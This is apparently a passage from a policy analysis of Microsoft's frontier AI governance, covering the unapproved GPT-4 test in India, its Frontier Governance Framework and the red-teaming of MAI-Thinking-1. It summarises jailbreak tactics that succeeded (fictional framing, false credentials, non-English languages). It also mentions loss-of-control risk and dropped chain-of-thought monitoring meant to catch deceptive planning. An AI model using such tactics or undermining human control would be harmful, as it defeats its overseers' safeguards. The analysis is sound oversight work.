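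Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, had told the Times that the India tests did not involve GPT-4. Microsoft later reversed itself and confirmed that it had tested the model on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Madhyamam Online places the reversal after the New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026. That timing comes from this one report, so the reversal may have come earlier.

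As Madhyamam Online describes it, Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 but not the missing approval. The evidence for the latter comes from journalists with sources inside OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that Microsoft ran the test without the joint committee's approval and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell his board. Windows Central repeated the same claim from a Wall Street Journal report, which probably draws on Hagey's work and so adds little evidence.

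The New Yorker's investigation carries more weight as a second source because its reporters drew on more than 100 interviews as well as internal documents. *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its account of an OpenAI employee taking a director, Tasha McCauley, aside after a meeting and asking whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just spent hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, said the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

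Madhyamam Online says both that OpenAI advised against the test and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership about it. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the advice came from less senior staff. But the accounts agree that Microsoft gave real users access to GPT-4 before the board had cleared it, and Microsoft no longer disputes that the test used the model.

This makes the October 2023 paper look worse than it did to the reviewers at the time. In it, Microsoft named GPT-4 as a model that had gone through the board's process. That can be true if the review came later, but a pre-release review is meant to happen before people use the model. The paper does not mention the India test, and nobody outside the two companies could have discovered the problem from what Microsoft published.

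The board may still have exercised some judgement. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. Still, the board's approval meant less if one company could run a test without it and the head of the other could misreport its decisions.

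It is unclear whether the board still exists. Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that OpenAI's new funding and partners did not change the terms of their relationship, but they amended those terms in April, and neither company appears to have said publicly what happened to the board. Even if it still meets, a body run jointly with OpenAI would be an odd place to review Claude, which an OpenAI competitor develops, or the models Microsoft now trains itself, so Microsoft needs its own thresholds and reviews for those models.

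## The 2024 Seoul commitments and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta, Naver of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. By 7 February 2025, the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), listed twenty signatories.

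Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the full text, which the policy archive AGORA (2024) reproduces, each company also promised to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples;
- describe how it would keep risks below those thresholds;
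- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them;
- explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its models and checking that it follows the framework.

The promise not to develop or deploy goes well beyond what Microsoft had said in 2023, when it offered safety plans and outside tests for its own highly capable models but named no point at which it would stop. The definition of a frontier model is also broader than in the White House text, since it includes models that match or surpass the most advanced ones, not just those that surpass them.

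A weakness of the commitments is that each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop. The signatories did accept that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which at least rules out thresholds too vague to apply. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Joins Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Other Tech Giants* quotes Microsoft's Brad Smith, rather than Crampton, calling the commitments an important acknowledgement of the role of safety frameworks.

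### From screening to release

Both versions of the framework, from February 2025 and February 2026, have thresholds for three dangerous capabilities: helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping someone carry out destructive cyberattacks; and doing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research. Under the current version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model goes through these steps:

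1. **Screening.** Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment", a set of benchmarks for general abilities such as scientific reasoning, tool use and software engineering. It does this during and after pre-training, after post-training and before deployment, then at least every six months.
2. **Deeper assessment.** If a model shows frontier capabilities, testers look for the dangerous ones directly. They try to draw out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it for the task, giving it tools or running several copies together. Their effort should reflect the resources a realistic attacker would have.
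3. **Rating.** The model gets a rating of low, medium, high or critical for each capability, before Microsoft adds safeguards.
4. **Safeguards.** A high or critical rating means further review and stronger protection. Microsoft can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor its use or release it first to a small group of trusted users.
5. **Re-rating.** Microsoft tests the model again, and every rating must now be low or medium. If the company finds a risk it cannot reduce enough, it promises to pause both development and deployment.
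6. **Decision.** The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to release the model. The staff recommending release must also argue that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

Microsoft screens only with benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%. The rule makes sense because a test that every leading model passes cannot be used to tell which is most capable. It also requires Microsoft to keep replacing benchmarks as models improve. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, would no longer qualify, since Microsoft's own MAI-Thinking-1 scores 97% on it.

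General benchmarks are a rather indirect way to look for dangerous capabilities. A model with unremarkable general scores could still be unusually good at hacking if its developer had trained it heavily on security work. Microsoft calls general benchmarks the most useful early signal for now and intends to move towards testing for dangerous capabilities directly.

Crampton's one formal role in the framework, as Chief Responsible AI Officer, is to review any update to Microsoft's practices under it before the company adopts the change. Microsoft does not say that she can veto a change, and it does not name her among the people who approve a model's release. She could take part in release decisions as a delegate, but Microsoft does not specify whether she does.

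Microsoft's executives thus make the final decisions about products the company wants to sell. Microsoft also has internal audit, board oversight and an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, all of which are inside the company too.

### How the autonomy rating works

Microsoft defines its autonomy levels partly by the hours or days of human work a model can do. A model that can do a few basic tasks, such as software work that takes a person less than an hour, rates low. One that can do a few hours' work but still needs a person to deal with complex errors rates medium. A model rates high if it can either do a range of tasks equal to several days' work and recover from complex errors by itself, or do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. To rate critical, it must be able to automate AI research and development completely, at a fraction of what human researchers cost.

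Suppose Microsoft trains a model that can work through several days' worth of tasks on a project unaided and fix its own mistakes. It rates high, so Microsoft cannot release it yet. The team might limit the model's tools or make it stop for human approval at important points. Testers then rate it again. If the model can still do several days' work without help, the rating stays high and the team has to add more safeguards. If it now needs people to step in after a few hours, it may rate medium, and the executives can consider releasing it.

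This is an awkward fit for a commercial product. Microsoft can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents without annoying many customers, but customers pay for coding agents because the agents can work unaided for a long time. Safeguards that actually lowered the rating to medium could remove much of the reason to buy the model.

Assessors can also reach a lower rating by considering factors outside the model, including how much the model adds to what people can already get from existing tools and openly available models. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of one release, but it means that a model's rating could fall because a competitor had released something equally dangerous. If every developer reasoned this way, the total risk could keep rising while each new model appeared to add little.

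Microsoft says it uses descriptions rather than numerical cut-offs because they offer flexibility while the science of measuring these risks is still young. A fixed score on today's tests might mean little in a year, or might not suit a different kind of model. This is a decent argument, particularly for biology, where no benchmark score translates neatly into the chance of an attack. But much then depends on terms such as "meaningful uplift", which Microsoft uses for both weapons and cyberattacks without defining how much help is meaningful. Two honest assessors could disagree about the same results. Microsoft could keep its descriptions and still publish, for each model, the test results that would lead it to assign a high rating. That would come closer to the Seoul standard of thresholds whose breach someone can assess.

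The security rules also depend on the rating. For a high-risk model, Microsoft promises to protect against most cybercrime groups and insider threats, with measures that include encrypting the weights and tightly limiting access. At this level it does not promise to stop a determined foreign intelligence service, which seems a serious gap in a framework about national security. The strongest measures are for critical models, and Microsoft says security practices for those need further work.

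### What changed in February 2026

The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), was entirely voluntary. By the time Microsoft revised it, the EU had finalised a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California and New York had passed laws on frontier models. Microsoft said these developments prompted the update.

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 | Effect |
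|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | Adds loss of control and harmful manipulation, without thresholds | Slightly tighter |
| Models to screen | Any trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or expected to have frontier capabilities | Any subject to frontier rules in laws such as those of the EU, California and New York | Mixed |
| Fine-tuned models | No separate rule | Screened if fine-tuning uses more than a third of the base model's compute | Clearer, but a high bar |
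| Screening after post-training | Not a separate step | Required | Tighter |
| Repeat of deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the model's risk | Looser |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months | Looser |
| Publishing revisions | At the time of adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days, if material | Tighter |

The new screening step matters because a test at the end of pre-training can miss a large part of what the finished model can do. Developers now get much of a model's reasoning ability from reinforcement learning after pre-training.

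The change to repeat assessments is the most worrying of those that loosened the framework. A model's risk can grow even if the model stays the same, because people outside Microsoft discover better prompts or build better tools around it. Under a fixed six-month schedule, testers would have had to reassess the model anyway. Under the new rule, they only have to do so once somebody notices a material change. The general screening still happens every six months and may catch some of these cases.

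Two of the new time limits follow California's law, which requires the large developers it covers to review their frameworks every year and publish material changes within 30 days. Yearly reviews are half as frequent as Microsoft had promised, though companies often adjust voluntary policies to match new laws.

Adding loss of control to the framework is welcome, since neither Microsoft's 2023 promises nor the framework's first version treated it as a separate danger. Microsoft defines it as a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. Harmful manipulation means distorting people's behaviour or beliefs at scale. For both, the company says only that it is still researching how to test a model and how much risk to accept. Without a threshold, nobody can say when a model would need extra safeguards or when Microsoft would have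 to stop. Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct from September 2026 stresses human oversight, but it states how models should behave and cannot replace a test of whether people can still control them.

Microsoft also removed a sentence about automatically monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, and did not record the removal in the change log. The first version listed this monitoring as a measure Microsoft used "as appropriate", which was a weak commitment, but it was the safeguard in the document most relevant to catching a model that was planning to deceive its users.

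In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft said that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". On paper, that is hard to reconcile with the new schedules. Perhaps Microsoft's teams still work as they did before and the company has only promised less, but that would still allow it to do less later.

### Why the computing trigger matters

The 10^26 FLOP trigger would have become outdated if Microsoft had relied on it alone. Better algorithms let developers get more from each operation, so a fixed threshold can miss very capable models. In the 2025 version of the framework, Microsoft called the link between pre-training compute and performance imperfect and said it would revisit the threshold as training became more efficient and as developers found ways to improve models outside pre-training.

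The first version of the framework had a second trigger, under which Microsoft would screen any model it was optimising for frontier capabilities or otherwise expected to have them, regardless of how much computing it used. That rule depended on the company's own judgement, but it could have caught an efficient model below the computing threshold.

The 2026 version replaces both triggers with thresholds set by law. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and applies its strictest rules to it, while California and New York use 10^26. The EU's threshold is a tenth of Microsoft's old one, so the new framework should cover many models that the old threshold would have missed. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk. But Microsoft no longer promises to screen a model just because it expects the model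 to be very capable, and if legislators raise the thresholds, the framework will cover fewer models.

It is unclear whether MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's most prominent reasoning model, announced in June 2026, was ever subject to the framework. Training computation is commonly estimated as six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the model, gives 35 billion active parameters and 33.55 trillion tokens, which works out at about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, below even the EU figure. This estimate excludes reinforcement learning, because the amount of computing it used is unknown. If reinforcement learning added more than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would cross the EU line.

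The older version might not have covered the model either, because the 2025 definition of frontier capabilities required performance beyond the existing frontier, and Microsoft AI says the model "does not lead the field".

### Models from OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft writes that the framework "governs first party frontier model development", meaning the models Microsoft trains itself. The framework covers a model from OpenAI or Anthropic only if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If Microsoft does not know that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Ordinary customisation uses far less compute than this.

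The narrower reading of the 2026 wording is much more likely, because Microsoft would hardly need a special rule for fine-tuned third-party models if the framework already covered the originals. The wording could be read more broadly, since it covers "any model" subject to frontier rules, which presumably includes the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models.

When Microsoft sells an unmodified GPT or Claude model, its framework does not require it to rate the model for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Seoul commitments and have their own frameworks, and it would be wasteful for every cloud provider to repeat every test. Microsoft also has its Responsible AI Standard and, at least in the past, ran the Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. Even so, most of the frontier models its customers use are rated by the companies that built them, and the best-known document about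 Microsoft's frontier risks mostly concerns other models.

In February 2025 the framework had little to apply to. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing its own research into artificial general intelligence and capped the size of the models it could train. Those limits were ending by November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team.

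### What Microsoft has published about testing its own models

Microsoft AI's red teamers tested MAI-Thinking-1 in fifteen rounds during development, trying more than 2,170 scenarios across 25 types of harm, usually over five to ten turns of conversation. Tactics that kept working included fictional framing and false claims to professional credentials. Microsoft used the findings in training, and attacks in the main problem areas succeeded about 22% less often against the final version. Microsoft's central AI Red Team and outside vendors also tested the model and found that it would give answers in languages such as Yoruba, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to give in English. Microsoft AI says further training closed much of that gap.

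In a separate jailbreak test, the model performed roughly as well as its competitors. Simple attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, but attacks that adapted to the model's responses succeeded 26.8% of the time, compared with 25.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 32.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

All this mostly measures whether the model will refuse. The framework's ratings depend on what a model could help someone do, but Microsoft AI wrote that structured tests of dangerous capabilities and "uplift" were "out of scope for this release". Those tests would show whether the model makes it easier to build a weapon. More than a quarter of adaptive attacks succeeded, so the model's refusals are not a good reason to skip them. The internal red team also did not test how agents use tools, although Microsoft promotes the model for coding work that involves reading files, running tests and fixing errors.

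In the framework, Microsoft promises to publish the risk classification of models that go through it. The safety sections of the technical report don't give one for MAI-Thinking-1, and neither does Microsoft AI's announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), which was updated when the model was released as a public preview on 12 August. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, written for the earlier private preview, refers readers to the technical report for safety, and its fields for an acceptable use policy and a public data summary are empty. The most likely explanation is that Microsoft considered the model too far from the frontier to need the deeper assessment. That may well be right, but a short statement of the screening result would have let outsiders check.

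Microsoft has published more about how it tests its image models. For MAI-Image-1, the team tested the raw model, then added filters and tested again with its own adversarial prompts and a public benchmark. For the next version, people reviewed more than 2,000 generated images. These tests concerned violent, sexual and child-safety content rather than the dangers the framework covers.

Microsoft gives less detail about cyber capabilities. In its September 2026 post on its transparency report, the company says that it applies some of its most rigorous measures to the systems with the most significant cyber capabilities, without naming the systems or giving their ratings. The post has no byline in the text, but the company's blog index, *Responsible AI*, credits it to Crampton.

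### Crampton on government testing

Governments may be able to fill part of this gap. On 5 May 2026 Crampton announced agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. In Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, she argued that companies have to work with governments to test for national security risks, because government agencies have expertise that nobody else has. This is true of some weapons work, where the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is secret.

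The American agreement includes research on adversarial testing, with shared data sets and reproducible methods. The British one covers tests for dangerous capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards, and how chatbots affect people in sensitive conversations. Both also involve work on Microsoft's frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the American agreement alongside similar ones with Google DeepMind and xAI, and said they provide for evaluations before deployment.

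Crampton did not say that every frontier model would go to the institutes before release, or that either institute could delay one. She promised to share what Microsoft learns as the work progresses, but gave no schedule for publishing results. When Microsoft AI described the independent red teaming of MAI-Thinking-1 a month later, it named the company's own AI Red Team and outside vendors, but neither government institute.
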